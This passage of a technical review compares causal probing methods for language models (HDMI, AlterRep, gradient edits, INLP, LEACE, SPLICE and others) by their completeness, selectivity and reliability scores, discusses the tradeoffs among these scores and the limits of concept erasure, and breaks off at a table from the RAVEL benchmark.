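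On Pythia-70M, AlterRep changes the subject's number almost perfectly but also severely disrupts the distractor's, which gives it a reliability of 0.49. Canby and colleagues report a similar reliability, 0.519, for the much larger Pythia-6.9B.

FGSM's scores in the two studies are harder to reconcile, at 0.951 on Pythia-6.9B in one and 0.61 on Pythia-70M in the other. Model size and tuning may each explain some of the gap. The HDMI experiments list only three values of ε (0.5, 1 and 10), and the lowest is more than four times the best value for BERT's last layer. Embeddings in different models have different scales, so 0.5 isn't necessarily too strong for Llama 3, but the best setting could easily lie between two of the listed values or below all of them. HDMI's lead over FGSM and PGD is therefore an upper estimate of its advantage over well-tuned versions of those methods.

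The comparison with AlterRep is better supported, although it covers only two values of α, one of which is 0.1, the best setting on BERT. Even the weaker version of HDMI, which leaves out the original word's logit, scored 0.776 on Llama 3, just above AlterRep's 0.774.

HDMI receives the exact pair of verb forms for each sentence, such as "locks" and "lock", while the probe-based methods are given only the target, such as a plural subject. Tuning the other methods would not remove this advantage. But HDMI needs no training sentences, and the paper lists a single strength setting for all its tests. The researchers tuned the other methods' settings on the sentences reserved for interventional probes, not on the test data.

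#### Results on matched sentence pairs

The paper also uses 12 sets of sentences from CausalGym, each built around one grammatical phenomenon. Every item is a pair of prompts that differ only in the target property. For example, "John walked because" should be followed by "he", and "Jane walked because" by "she". The table shows HDMI's reliability on 11 of these sets beside that of the best competing method.

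| CausalGym set | HDMI, Llama 3 | Best other, Llama 3 | HDMI, Pythia-70M | Best other, Pythia-70M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement, relative clause | 1.00 | FGSM 1.00 | 1.00 | FGSM, PGD 1.00 |
| Verb agreement, prepositional phrase | 0.97 | FGSM 0.91 | 0.97 | PGD 0.92 |
| Reflexive pronouns, relative clause | 1.00 | FGSM 1.00 | 1.00 | AlterRep 0.67 |
| Reflexive pronouns, prepositional phrase | 0.90 | AlterRep 0.79 | 0.95 | FGSM 0.94 |
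| Gender agreement | 1.00 | AlterRep, FGSM 1.00 | 1.00 | FGSM, PGD 1.00 |
| Licensing of "any" | 1.00 | AlterRep, FGSM 1.00 | 1.00 | AlterRep, FGSM, PGD 0.67 |
| Subordination, relative clause | 0.95 | AlterRep 0.93 | 1.00 | AlterRep 0.76 |
| Subordination, prepositional phrase | 0.95 | FGSM 0.97 | 0.85 | AlterRep 0.70 |
| Cleft sentences | 0.99 | FGSM 1.00 | 1.00 | PGD 0.98 |
| Filler-gap, hierarchy | 0.91 | FGSM 1.00 | 1.00 | FGSM, PGD 1.00 |
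| Filler-gap, subject | 0.63 | FGSM 0.96 | 1.00 | AlterRep 0.68 |

In a filler-gap sentence, a word such as "what" stands in for a noun phrase missing later in the sentence, as in "I know what the boy saw". On the remaining set, filler-gap sentences with a prepositional phrase, HDMI scored lower than AlterRep on Llama 3 and slightly lower than FGSM and PGD on Pythia-70M.

The abstract of *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* describes HDMI as consistently more reliable than earlier methods. That is fair for Pythia-70M, where HDMI leads on eight sets, ties on three and loses one. On Llama 3, it leads on three, ties on four and loses five. Its worst result on Llama 3 is for filler-gap sentences with a missing subject, where it comes last of the four methods. It changes the target property completely, but its selectivity is 0.47, while FGSM and PGD leave the non-target property unchanged.

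Many of the perfect scores carry little information, because the preposition that serves as the non-target property hardly varies in some sets. Some of the Llama 3 scores also look doubtful. HDMI's three scores are identical to four decimal places on both subordination sets, and so are AlterRep's, even though the sets contain different sentences. FGSM's and PGD's scores differ between the two sets, as expected.

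Pushing every embedding to the same side would explain the recurring 0.67 on Pythia-70M. Each pair supplies one edit in each direction, for instance from singular to plural and from plural to singular, so a method that did this would succeed on half the edits. Its completeness would be 0.5, and with perfect selectivity its reliability would be 0.67. AlterRep has a completeness of exactly 0.5000 on four sets, probably because it writes the same value into every embedding rather than half-changing each one. That would make it useless as a counterfactual method despite its respectable score.

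### Can an edit computed from the output test what the model uses?

The argument for HDMI is that it avoids a weakness of probes. A probe learns a boundary between singular and plural, but an edit across that boundary may not change the information the model uses to choose a verb. HDMI edits the embedding to shift the model's relative probabilities of "opens" and "open", so by construction the edit is in a direction that affects the verb.

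That guarantee is also a problem, because checking whether the output changed is informative only if it might not have changed. HDMI starts from the output, and at the last layer, K steps of size α raise the margin by Kα times the squared length of u_open − u_opens. If that difference had length 1, then 30 steps of size 1 would raise the margin by 30 and multiply the odds of "open" against "opens" by about ten trillion. The model would switch verbs even if it had never represented the subject's number.

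The two-number example shows how an edit can change the verb without changing the property. Let the embedding again be (2, 1), the list for "opens" be (1, 0), and the list for "open" be (0, 1). The logits are 2 and 1, so the model predicts "opens". Adding the difference between the lists, (−1, 1), to the embedding once gives (1, 2), and the model now predicts "open". But the validation probe with weights (1, 0) still gives singular a probability of 0.73, so completeness is only 0.27. Adding the difference three times instead gives (−1, 4) and raises completeness to 0.73.

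HDMI is evaluated only with validation probes, because using the changed verb as evidence would be circular. This reverses the usual experiment, since the intervention changes the model's preference between two words and the test is whether a probe for subject number detects the change. On Llama 3 it does, with a completeness of 0.94. The probe was trained on sentences with many different verbs, so in the model's last layer, the vector that separates "open" from "opens" must have something in common with the vectors for other verbs.

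HDMI's result is weaker evidence about the subject. In the probe's training sentences, a plural subject always comes with a plural verb. By the last layer, the embedding mainly determines the next word, so a probe can label nearly every subject correctly by detecting which verb form the model is about to produce. When HDMI switches the verb form, such a probe will label the subject plural even if the model's representation of "boy" is unchanged. The same ambiguity applies to the last-layer edits of Canby and colleagues, since their probes learn from the same labels. Their edits, though, could have left the verb unchanged, so a change of verb is at least informative.

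The paper defines the target property as one that directly governs the model's choice of the next word, which assumes what causal probing is supposed to find out. That assumption is safe for verb agreement, but it would be circular for a property whose role is in doubt, such as the phrase boundaries in the experiments of Elazar and colleagues. It also isn't clear which pair of words HDMI should use for phrase boundaries, since they have no equivalent of singular and plural forms.

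In the appendix, the researchers extended HDMI to edit whole passages. In one example, they used it to change "his" to "her" in a sentence about a boy who took his own bag. The model then began a new sentence with "She", which they take as a sign that the edit had completely changed the encoded gender. But the subject of the edited sentence was still "the boy", and the model could have chosen "She" by reading the "her" already in the text. The example therefore doesn't establish that the edit spread beyond its target word.

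HDMI could be tested more rigorously if its edits were scored on different words from the ones used to compute them. For example, an edit computed from "opens" and "open" could be scored on whether the model now prefers "are" to "is", or "themselves" to "itself" later in the sentence. The multi-word version of HDMI is a step toward this. It adds the logits of several plural verbs and subtracts those of several singular ones, which reduces the influence of anything peculiar to one verb. All the reported scores come from the single-pair version.

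Editing an earlier layer would also help, because the embedding there does not yet determine the verb, and the gradient shows which changes would most affect the model's eventual choice. If an edit along the gradient also flipped the output of a probe for the subject's number, that would be good evidence that the model uses that encoding to choose the verb. An unchanged probe output would be much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the edit might have forced the verb in some other way.

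## Why higher completeness can cost selectivity

When Canby and colleagues raised each method's strength settings, completeness generally rose and selectivity fell, but the shape of this tradeoff curve differed between methods. Each method's best score is one point on its curve.

### How the scores change with strength

At ε = 0.005, the lowest setting tested, a gradient edit hardly moves the embedding. Selectivity should then be close to 1, and completeness close to the small probability that the validation probe gave to the wrong value before the edit. As ε rises, completeness climbs towards 1. Reliability also climbs at first, but it peaks and then falls because selectivity keeps dropping after completeness is almost perfect. On the last layer of Pythia-160M, the gradient methods lose only a little selectivity as completeness rises. On BERT they lose much more, and FGSM's selectivity is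 already down to 0.40 at its most reliable setting.

At α = 0, AlterRep makes the same edit as INLP, so its curve starts from an embedding that has already been changed. On BERT's last layer, AlterRep's completeness reaches 1.00 by α = 0.1, so a larger α cannot raise completeness and can only reduce selectivity.

For INLP and RLACE, completeness and reliability level off at high ranks, in what Canby and colleagues describe as a "noisy" equilibrium. A likely reason is that the first directions removed contain most of the information about the subject's number that a linear classifier can use. Removing more directions then has little further effect and leaves the nonlinear information in place. On BERT, INLP did best at rank 8 and RLACE at rank 33, but these exact ranks probably mean little because the curve is flat and noisy.

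The harmonic mean determines where reliability peaks. If a slightly stronger setting raises completeness C by ΔC and lowers selectivity S by ΔS, reliability improves only when

ΔC / C² > ΔS / S²

For FGSM on BERT, with C = 0.89 and S = 0.40, keeping reliability from falling requires a gain of about 5 points of completeness for each further point of selectivity lost, and completeness can rise by only 11 points. When the two scores are equal, a one-point gain in completeness offsets a one-point loss in selectivity.

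### When two properties share a direction

The two-number example shows how an edit to one property can damage another. The embedding is again h = (2, 1), and the probe for the subject's number has weights w = (0.8, 0.6). Assume the validation probe for the subject's number has the same weights, so that transfer between probes is not an issue. Earlier examples used the direction (1, 0) for a validation probe for the subject's number, but here it belongs to a probe for the distractor's number. Each probe applies σ to its score to get a probability.

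Before any edit, the distractor's score is 2, which gives singular a probability of 0.88. Projection moves the embedding to (0.24, −0.32), where the subject's score is 0, so completeness is 1. But the distractor's score drops to 0.24 and its probability to 0.56, so selectivity is about 0.64. Reflection moves the embedding twice as far, to (−1.52, −1.64), and the distractor's probability falls to 0.18.

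| Edit | Subject's score | Distractor's score | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 0 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| AlterRep, α = 0.1 | −0.22 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| AlterRep, α = 0.5 | −1.1 | −0.64 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AlterRep, α = 1 | −2.2 | −1.52 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| AlterRep, α = 4 | −8.8 | −6.8 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| FGSM, ε = 2 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

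The damage occurs because the two directions are not perpendicular. The dot product of (1, 0) and w is 0.8, so moving the embedding along w changes the distractor's score by 0.8 times the distance moved. Projection moves the embedding by 2.2 and lowers the score by 1.76, while reflection moves it by 4.4 and lowers the score by 3.52.

If the distractor's direction were orthogonal to w, projection and reflection would not change its score. For example, the score along (0.6, −0.8), which is orthogonal to w, stays at 0.4 after either edit, so selectivity is 1 at every α. FGSM can still change this score, because it changes every number by the same amount instead of moving along w. At ε = 2, it raises the score from 0.4 to 0.8, and selectivity drops to 0.85.

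### Correlated training data

The same scores can arise when the model encodes the two properties separately but the probe combines them. Suppose the model stores the distractor's number only in the first coordinate of the embedding and the subject's only in the second. A clean probe for the subject would have weights (0, 1), and projecting out that direction would give (2, 0), which removes the subject's number and leaves the distractor's unchanged. If training produces weights (0.8, 0.6) instead, the projection gives (0.24, −0.32), which nearly removes the distractor's number and moves the subject's slightly past 0 to the wrong side.

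Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can rely on a second property even when doing so does not make it more accurate. They assume that the embedding's numbers split cleanly into two groups, one for the target property and one for everything else, and that the first group alone separates the classes perfectly. The classifier maximises its margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training examples.

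Suppose the singular sentence nearest the boundary has features (1, 0.5), the nearest plural sentence has features (−1, −0.5), and only the first feature belongs to the target property. A classifier that uses only the first feature has a margin of 1. One that also uses the second feature, with half as much weight, has a margin of about 1.12, so training that maximizes the margin favors the second classifier. The two features only have to be correlated in the few examples nearest the boundary.

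Kumar and colleagues note that, under mild conditions, ordinary logistic training on separable data approaches the maximum-margin solution if it runs long enough. Their proof also assumes that the embeddings are centred on zero and the encoder is frozen. Real embeddings are rarely separable, but Kumar and colleagues assume separability because it makes the probe's task easier.

They then show that when INLP uses such a probe, the first projection mixes the two groups of features, and later projections can't separate them again. In the worst case, the probe relies entirely on the wrong features, so the first projection damages those and leaves the target property untouched. Each further round also shrinks the embeddings, as long as it finds a new direction along which they are nonzero, until nothing remains.

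#### Experiments at different levels of correlation

To test this, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers that had no reason to use the property INLP would remove. One classifier predicted whether a sentence contradicts another, and the property to remove was the presence of negation words such as "never". Each classifier's training examples all had the same value of that property, so a selective removal should have left its accuracy unchanged.

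Instead, INLP eventually reduced the classifier to guessing on the contradiction task at every level of correlation tested except zero. On two sets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60%. On artificial sentences, it fell to 50% at every level, including zero, and fell sooner when the correlation was stronger. The drop at zero correlation fits the theory's claim that enough rounds of projection will destroy useful information even if the probes are clean.

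Stopping the projections early did not solve the problem. In the artificial data, Kumar and colleagues could add or remove the unwanted property in the text itself and measure how the classifier's output changed. When the two labels agreed in 80% of examples, accuracy began to drop at about the seventh projection. By then, changing the unwanted property shifted the classifier's output probability by around 25 percentage points, although it had barely affected the output before. A researcher who took the drop in accuracy as evidence that the original classifier used the property would have been wrong.

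Canby and colleagues' objection that earlier critiques concern only retrained models is not quite right for this paper, whose main INLP experiments keep the task classifier frozen. They are right that it tests linear removal and not counterfactual edits. (It also tests adversarial training, which changes the model.)

#### How much correlation explains

Canby and colleagues left the natural correlation in number between subject and distractor in the data for their interventional probes, which may account for some of the lost selectivity. But the correlation is weak. The two nouns agree in number in 70% of the roughly 50,000 test sentences with a distractor, compared with 64% if they were independent. The correlation also can't explain why gradient edits have a selectivity of about 0.4 on BERT and above 0.9 on GPT-2, since the sentences for both models come from the same corpus.

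Training the interventional probes on the natural data and again on a subset without the correlation would measure the correlation's effect directly. The published comparison includes only probes trained on the natural data.

### Flexible probes and overshooting

Davies and Khakzar expected more expressive interventions to gain completeness at the expense of selectivity. In theory, these interventions may change the target property more completely but also alter other properties more, which makes a change in the model's behaviour harder to attribute to the target property. A nonlinear probe can use more features of the embedding than a linear one, including features that are only correlated with the target property.

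The results for the five models don't support this as a general rule. Gradient methods with neural network probes kept both completeness and selectivity high on GPT-2 and the Pythia models, while AlterRep, which uses linear probes, did worse. The expected pattern appears only in BERT's last three layers. Flexibility may therefore be harmful only when it brings in misleading features or when a linear boundary was already good enough.

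Overshooting is a simpler cause, and it affects every counterfactual method. Completeness is a probability, so it levels off as the embedding moves past the boundary. In the two-number example, moving the embedding 2.2 units past the boundary raises completeness from 0.50 to 0.90. Moving it another 2.2 units raises completeness only to 0.99, but changes the distractor's score by as much as the first move did.

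Some of the scores in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* look like the two ends of a tradeoff curve between completeness and selectivity. On filler-gap sentences with a prepositional phrase, FGSM had a completeness of 0.98 and a selectivity of 0.05 on Llama 3, compared with a completeness of 0.45 and a selectivity above 0.99 on Pythia-70M. The search tried only three values of ε, so it may have missed a better compromise. The paper suggests varying the step size in its own method, HDMI, to gain selectivity without giving up completeness, which would make sense if the fixed 30 steps often go too far.

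### Whether the trade-off is inherent

Canby and colleagues call the trade-off "inherent" in their abstract. Some of it follows from how selectivity is defined. Selectivity is at its maximum of 1 when an intervention changes nothing, so any edit that disturbs the distractor must lower it. A curve of selectivity against intervention strength therefore starts at 1 and can only fall or stay flat.

An edit can score high on both measures. PGD's reliability of 0.98 on GPT-2 means that its completeness and selectivity are both at least 0.96. A tradeoff between settings of one method also may not appear between different methods. On Llama 3, the full version of HDMI, which subtracts the original word's logit from the new one's, was 0.20 more complete than the version that ignores the original word, at almost the same selectivity.

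#### Two fixed linear probes allow a perfect edit

In the two-number example, the trade-off comes from moving along w, but an edit can move in other directions. Moving straight down from (2, 1) to (2, −6.33) gives the subject a score of −2.2, the same as reflection does, and leaves the distractor's score at 2. Completeness is then 0.90 and selectivity is 1. Moving only to (2, −2.67) is a perfect removal with the same selectivity.

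With linear probes, such an edit exists whenever the two directions aren't parallel. In 768 dimensions, it can protect many other properties at once, provided that the target's direction isn't a combination of theirs. But it has to move the representation 1/sin θ times as far as the direct edit does, where θ is the angle between the two directions. That factor is 1.67 in the example, and it would be about 7 if the dot product of the two directions were 0.99 instead of 0.8.

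A longer edit is more likely to push the embedding outside the range that the model normally produces, and it may damage properties that nobody has a probe for. The researcher also has to know the distractor's direction in advance. These problems can remain even when selectivity is 1, because completeness and selectivity don't measure them.

#### What linear erasure requires

Research on concept erasure has the stricter goal of stopping even a newly trained classifier from recovering the property. *LEACE* proves that linear classifiers fail exactly when the mean embedding is the same for every value of the property. With a convex loss, replacing every embedding with the mean of its class never raises a linear classifier's average loss. If the singular and plural means are the same, the classifier therefore does no better than one that ignores the embedding.

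The LEACE method finds the affine edit (a linear transformation plus a constant) that meets this condition with the smallest average squared change to the embeddings. It rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in all directions, projects out the direction correlated with the property, then undoes the rescaling. A small average change is only a proxy for selectivity, because a small change in the wrong direction can still flip the distractor's number.

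Equal means also don't guarantee that the property is fully removed. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that nonlinear classifiers may still recover it. Even a linear score may rank examples better than chance, since ranking depends on more than the means.

When two properties are correlated in the data, this stricter goal makes a trade-off unavoidable. Suppose an edit makes the singular and plural means equal and leaves a linear distractor score unchanged in every sentence. Because the score is linear, its average after the edit must be the same for singular and plural subjects. The edit didn't change any scores, so the averages must also have been equal before it. But in the Wikipedia sentences, plural distractors are about twice as common after plural subjects, so the averages will differ for any accurate distractor probe, and no edit can meet both conditions.

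Causal probing doesn't need to meet that standard, because the model stays frozen. After the move to (2, −2.67), a probe with weights w can no longer detect the subject's number, although a new classifier could still guess it from the intact distractor. The proof therefore doesn't show that the trade-off is inherent to removal as Canby and colleagues define it.

#### Erasure that protects a second property

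*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) adds a second condition to LEACE. Its method, SPLICE, makes the target property linearly unpredictable and leaves the covariance between the embeddings and another property unchanged. For a two-valued property such as the distractor's number, this preserves the difference between the singular and plural means. Both conditions can be met as long as the directions associated with the two properties don't overlap after the rescaling step. The limit above still applies to SPLICE, because it preserves averages over the data and not the distractor's score in each sentence.

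They also prove that this extra care makes no difference if someone later trains a new linear classifier without regularisation, because all projections that remove the same directions then lead to the same predictions. The choice between them matters when the model is frozen, as in causal probing.

One experiment applied SPLICE to the last layer of three Llama models, using prompts about professions, to remove gender stereotypes (as in "plumber") while keeping factual gender (as in "waitress"). It measured the factor by which each kind of cue multiplied the odds of "he" over "she", where 1 means no effect.

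| Model | Edit | Effect of stereotype | Effect of factual gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| | LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| | SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| | LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| | SPLICE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

On Llama 3, SPLICE and LEACE both removed slightly more than the whole stereotype effect, but SPLICE preserved more of the factual effect. On Llama 2, SPLICE made the factual effect much stronger than in the unedited model. That may be welcome for debiasing, but it would be unselective as a causal probing edit, because it changes the model's use of a property that should have stayed the same. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that SPLICE prioritizes preserving the covariance over keeping the edit small, and that it sometimes fails in middle layers.

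Preservation is weaker when a method enforces it less strictly. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026), a paper on image generators, discusses an earlier method that includes preservation as one term in a least-squares objective. Because that objective minimises the total error, individual concepts can still be poorly preserved, particularly when they are correlated with the erased concept or not orthogonal to it.

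#### Limits from information theory

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) asks how much of an embedding can survive if no classifier of any kind may recover the property. The answer is an upper bound:

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

Here X is the original embedding, Z is the edited one, and A is the property. The left side is the information Z retains about X, and the right side is the uncertainty about X once A is known. The unavoidable loss is therefore the information X carries about A. When 69.8% of subjects are singular, this is at most 0.88 bits, which is very little for an embedding of a whole sentence.

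The bound assumes that there are finitely many possible embeddings and that each occurs with only one value of the property. Reaching the bound also seems to require that the embeddings for each value follow the same distribution, apart from relabelling. In experiments on artificial data that met this condition, the paper's own method reached the bound. INLP and LEACE kept a lot of other information but left much of the property in place, while two nonlinear methods erased the property well but lost most of the other information. When the distributions differed, the paper's method still erased the property perfectly but kept less of the other information than the bound allows.

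Retaining the most information doesn't guarantee selectivity, though. For example, suppose the subject is singular in embeddings x₁ and x₂ and plural in x₃ and x₄, while the distractor is singular in x₁ and x₄ and plural in x₂ and x₃. If all four embeddings are equally likely, merging x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄ erases the subject's number and keeps one bit, the most that can remain after that erasure, but it also erases the distractor's number. Merging x₁ with x₄ and x₂ with x₃ also keeps one bit, which is the distractor's number. A frozen model may still be unable to use that bit, since the edit may have stored it in a form that the later layers were never trained to use.

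Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, study the linear version of this question. They split the embedding into a part that lies in the concept's subspace and a part perpendicular to it. In their derivation, once the concept's value is fixed, discarding the first part loses exactly the information it carries about other things, so nothing is lost only if it carries no such information. The derivation assumes that the two parts contribute information separately, with no overlap and nothing that emerges only from combining them. An embedding that stores the two nouns' numbers jointly could violate this assumption.

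#### Counterfactual edits

Most of this theory is about removing concepts, but the methods with the highest scores are counterfactual. *MidSteer* (2026) extends the linear framework to switching a concept. Switching reverses the sign of the covariance between embeddings and concept, whereas erasure brings it to zero. Reversing all of the covariance is the wrong target for causal probing when properties are correlated. Part of the covariance with the subject's number comes from the distractor, so the edit would change the distractor too. A precise edit would turn "the boy with the keys" into "the boys with the keys" and leave the distractor's part of the covariance unchanged.

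None of these results proves that a counterfactual edit must have low selectivity when scored with fixed, nonlinear validation probes, as in the main comparison. An experiment could test how much of BERT's loss of selectivity is avoidable by adding a term to the gradient attack that penalises any change in a distractor probe's output, then scoring the edits with separately trained validation probes. If selectivity rose well above 0.40 at the same completeness, the loss would come largely from the existing methods. If it hardly changed, that would suggest that BERT's last layer entangles the two grammatical numbers, although a poor distractor probe could produce the same result.

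## Checking the scores against the model's behaviour

Completeness and selectivity describe a probe's output, but causal probing is meant to explain the model's output. Canby and colleagues therefore also check whether their edits change the verb form the model predicts. They pass each edited last-layer embedding to the step that turns embeddings into word probabilities, and measure how often the correct verb form still gets a higher probability than the wrong one. They subtract this accuracy from the model's accuracy without the edit, which is 98.62% for BERT.

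### The fall in agreement accuracy

Canby and colleagues plot the fall in accuracy against reliability for BERT, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, with one point for each method and strength setting. With most methods, more reliable settings lower accuracy more. More complete edits also lower it more. AlterRep and the gradient methods, which are consistently more complete than INLP and RLACE, reduce accuracy to nearly zero.

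The gradient methods break the pattern at high strengths. Once ε passes its most reliable value, reliability drops but accuracy keeps falling, so the curve on the plot bends backwards. INLP and RLACE also break the pattern at high ranks, where their completeness and reliability fluctuate while the fall in accuracy stays about the same.

The backward bend suggests that accuracy depends more on completeness, or on the strength of the edit, than on reliability. When a gradient edit is weak, strengthening it raises completeness faster than it lowers selectivity, so completeness and reliability rise together and either could explain the fall in accuracy. After reliability peaks, it falls while completeness continues to rise, and accuracy keeps dropping.

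### What a large fall can show

Suppose BERT chooses the verb using only the subject's number. A perfect reversal would then make it choose the wrong form wherever it used to choose the right one, and accuracy would fall by about 97 points, to about 1%. A perfect removal would leave BERT with no basis for choosing. If it then chose each form half the time, accuracy would fall by about 49 points, to 50%. If it always chose the singular, it would still be right for the 69.8% of test sentences with a singular subject, and accuracy would fall by only about 29 points.

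A perfect reversal therefore lowers accuracy roughly two to three times as much as a perfect removal. AlterRep and the gradient methods would lower accuracy more than INLP and RLACE even if all the methods worked perfectly, so their larger drops are not evidence that they are more reliable. A fairer comparison would divide each drop by the drop expected from a perfect edit of the same type.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how strongly the model prefers one form. If a removal reduces the odds of "opens" against "open" from 1,000:1 to 2:1, "opens" is still more likely and accuracy doesn't change. A removal could therefore be almost complete without affecting accuracy.

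An edit can also lower accuracy by damaging the embedding. If the model can then only guess, its accuracy is about the same as after a perfect removal, so accuracy can't tell the two apart. Accuracy can tell damage from a reversal, because general damage would still leave about half the verbs correct, whereas an accuracy near zero means that the model picks the wrong form almost every time. The near-total drops in accuracy are good evidence that the counterfactual edits push the verb in the intended direction. They also show that the gradient edits change the model's behaviour, not just the validation probes' outputs.

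It is less certain that the push comes from the subject's number. Overwriting the distractor's number can't be the main cause, because about 83% of the sentences have no distractor. But the edit may have changed the features that select the verb without changing anything that represents "boy". This is hard to rule out in the last layer because, as with HDMI, the validation probe may only be detecting which verb form the model is about to produce. If so, completeness and the fall in accuracy may measure the same thing, and would rise together whatever had happened to the representation of the subject.

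Editing an earlier layer would be a stricter test, because the layers in between would have to convert the edited number into a verb form. Canby and colleagues acknowledge that their results might have differed there, and they don't claim to show that BERT uses its encoding of the subject's number. They take the trend as a strong sign that more complete methods give stronger results. The data support that claim, but they don't independently confirm that the reliability score measures what it should.

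### Choosing the strength setting by reliability

Canby and colleagues propose using the scores to set the strength of an edit before looking at the model's behaviour:

1. Train validation probes for the target property and at least one non-target property.
2. Edit labelled sentences at every strength setting, and calculate completeness and selectivity for each.
3. Keep the setting with the highest reliability.
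4. Run the model on embeddings edited at that setting, and measure the change in its output.

The order matters because a researcher who tunes ε by looking at accuracy tends to choose the setting with the largest effect. For the gradient methods, that setting is past the most reliable one, and the edit does more damage to the distractor there. Choosing the setting from probe scores alone keeps the desired result from influencing the choice. Canby and colleagues contrast this with Tucker and colleagues, who used edits of maximum strength, and Ravfogel and colleagues, who tried to minimise collateral damage.

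Even the most reliable setting may be bad. At its best ε on BERT's last layer, FGSM has a selectivity of only 0.40, so a change in the verb is still hard to interpret. Researchers could set a minimum for each score and abandon any method that can't meet both. They could also report the model's accuracy at every setting and mark the most reliable one, to show whether the conclusion depends on the choice of setting.

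Elazar and colleagues ran INLP until the newest linear classifier was at most one percentage point better than always giving the most common answer. This stopping rule depends only on the target property. For properties with many values, INLP removed a large part of the embedding before stopping, so they needed a way to distinguish the loss of the property from the loss of other information.

### Random directions and restored labels

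In one of their two controls, Elazar and colleagues removed as many directions as INLP did, but chose them at random. If this harms word prediction as much as INLP does, there is no evidence that BERT uses the property.

The second control restores the property by attaching 32 extra numbers to each edited embedding, with a different set for each value of the property, and retraining the word-prediction step to use them. If accuracy recovers, the loss of this property is enough to explain the earlier drop. If it doesn't, the edit must have removed something else as well.

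The table shows BERT's word prediction accuracy, in percent, when it can see the word it has to predict. Dependency labels give each word's grammatical role, such as subject or object. Each round of INLP adds one direction to the count for each possible label.

| Property removed | Directions | No edit | Random directions | INLP | INLP, label restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 94.12 | 12.31 | 7.05 | 73.78 |
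| Fine part of speech | 585 | 94.12 | 56.47 | 12.31 | 92.68 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 94.12 | 89.65 | 61.92 | 97.26 |
| Named entity type | 133 | 94.00 | 92.56 | 83.14 | 96.06 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 94.00 | 93.75 | 94.21 | 96.96 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 94.00 | 93.86 | 94.32 | 96.93 |

The evidence for coarse part of speech is convincing. Removing it lowers accuracy by 32 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowers it by fewer than 5, and restoring the label brings accuracy above its original level. Accuracy can exceed the original because restoring the label involves extra training and information. When Elazar and colleagues did the same with unedited embeddings, accuracy also rose by 3 to 4 points. Full recovery therefore means reaching about 97% or 98%, not the original 94%. Coarse part of speech reaches that level, but fine part of speech falls about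 5 points short.

The result for dependency labels is much weaker. INLP removed 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional embeddings, and removing 738 random directions was almost as harmful. Restoring the labels brought accuracy back only to 73.78%, which Elazar and colleagues take as a sign that the edit also removed unrelated features. They still list dependency information among the properties that matter for word prediction. When they repeated the test with the words masked, as in most of BERT's training, accuracy was 4.67% after both INLP and the random control, so that comparison provides no evidence either way.

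Masking also changes the result for phrase boundaries. Removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% by 0.8 points, and removing information about where they end lowered it by 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 points for random directions. These effects are small, but the same removals slightly improved accuracy on visible words. The finding that BERT doesn't use phrase boundaries may therefore apply only when the word it has to predict is visible in the input.

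Elazar and colleagues also measure how much each edit changes BERT's probabilities for all words, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes. This measure can detect a weakened preference that accuracy would miss. For coarse part of speech on visible words, the divergence was 3.21 after the INLP edit and 0.36 after the random one. For both phrase boundaries, it was 0.01 after either edit.

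Both controls have limits. Removing 264 random directions takes out about a third of the space but lowers BERT's performance by fewer than 5 points, so it does little damage. Removing almost any property that BERT encodes strongly might do more harm, even an irrelevant one. A stricter control would remove directions that predict an unrelated property as well as the original directions predict the target. Restoring the label requires retraining part of the model. It can show that the label makes up for what the edit removed, but the retrained part may have learned to work without other information that the original model used.

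### RAVEL and the effect on stated facts

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) extends the comparison with other properties. Its benchmark checks whether an edit changes one fact that a model gives about something without changing its other answers. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with four to six attributes for each. The attributes of a city, for example, are its country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude.

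The benchmark takes the new value from a second prompt, which can be worded differently from the first. While the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 processes "Paris is in the continent of", the edit replaces part of its embedding for "Paris" with the corresponding part from a prompt such as "Tokyo is a large city". If that part encodes the continent, the answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". When the prompt is "People in Paris speak", the same edit should leave the answer as "French".

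For an attribute A, the benchmark calculates three scores:

- Cause is the share of prompts about A for which the edited model gives the second entity's value.
- Isolate is the share of prompts about another attribute for which it still gives the first entity's value, averaged over all the other attributes.
- Disentangle = ½ (Cause + Isolate).

Cause corresponds to completeness and isolate to selectivity, but both depend on the word the model produces. The methods compared differ in how they choose which part of the embedding to replace. One of them, which Huang and colleagues call RLAP, uses the directions that RLACE finds. It replaces the embedding's component along those directions with the one from the second prompt, rather than deleting it, so RAVEL tests how directions derived from a probe affect the model's behaviour.

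RLAP had a disentangle score of 48.8% on entities not in the training data and 50.9% on new prompt wordings. Replacing the whole embedding scored 40.5% and 39.5%. The best method, multi-task distributed alignment search (MDAS), scored 60.1% and 65.6%. MDAS and its single-task version, DAS, learn their directions by running the edited model and rewarding the intended change in its answers. MDAS also rewards leaving the other attributes unchanged. Both train on the kind of result the benchmark measures, whereas RLAP learns only from attribute labels.

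The results for cities not in the training data show how much the choice of average matters. The last column, which isn't part of RAVEL, combines the reported averages in the same way as the reliability score. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents an embedding as a larger set of features, most of them zero.

| Method | Cause (%) | Isolate (%) | Disentangle (%) | Harmonic mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
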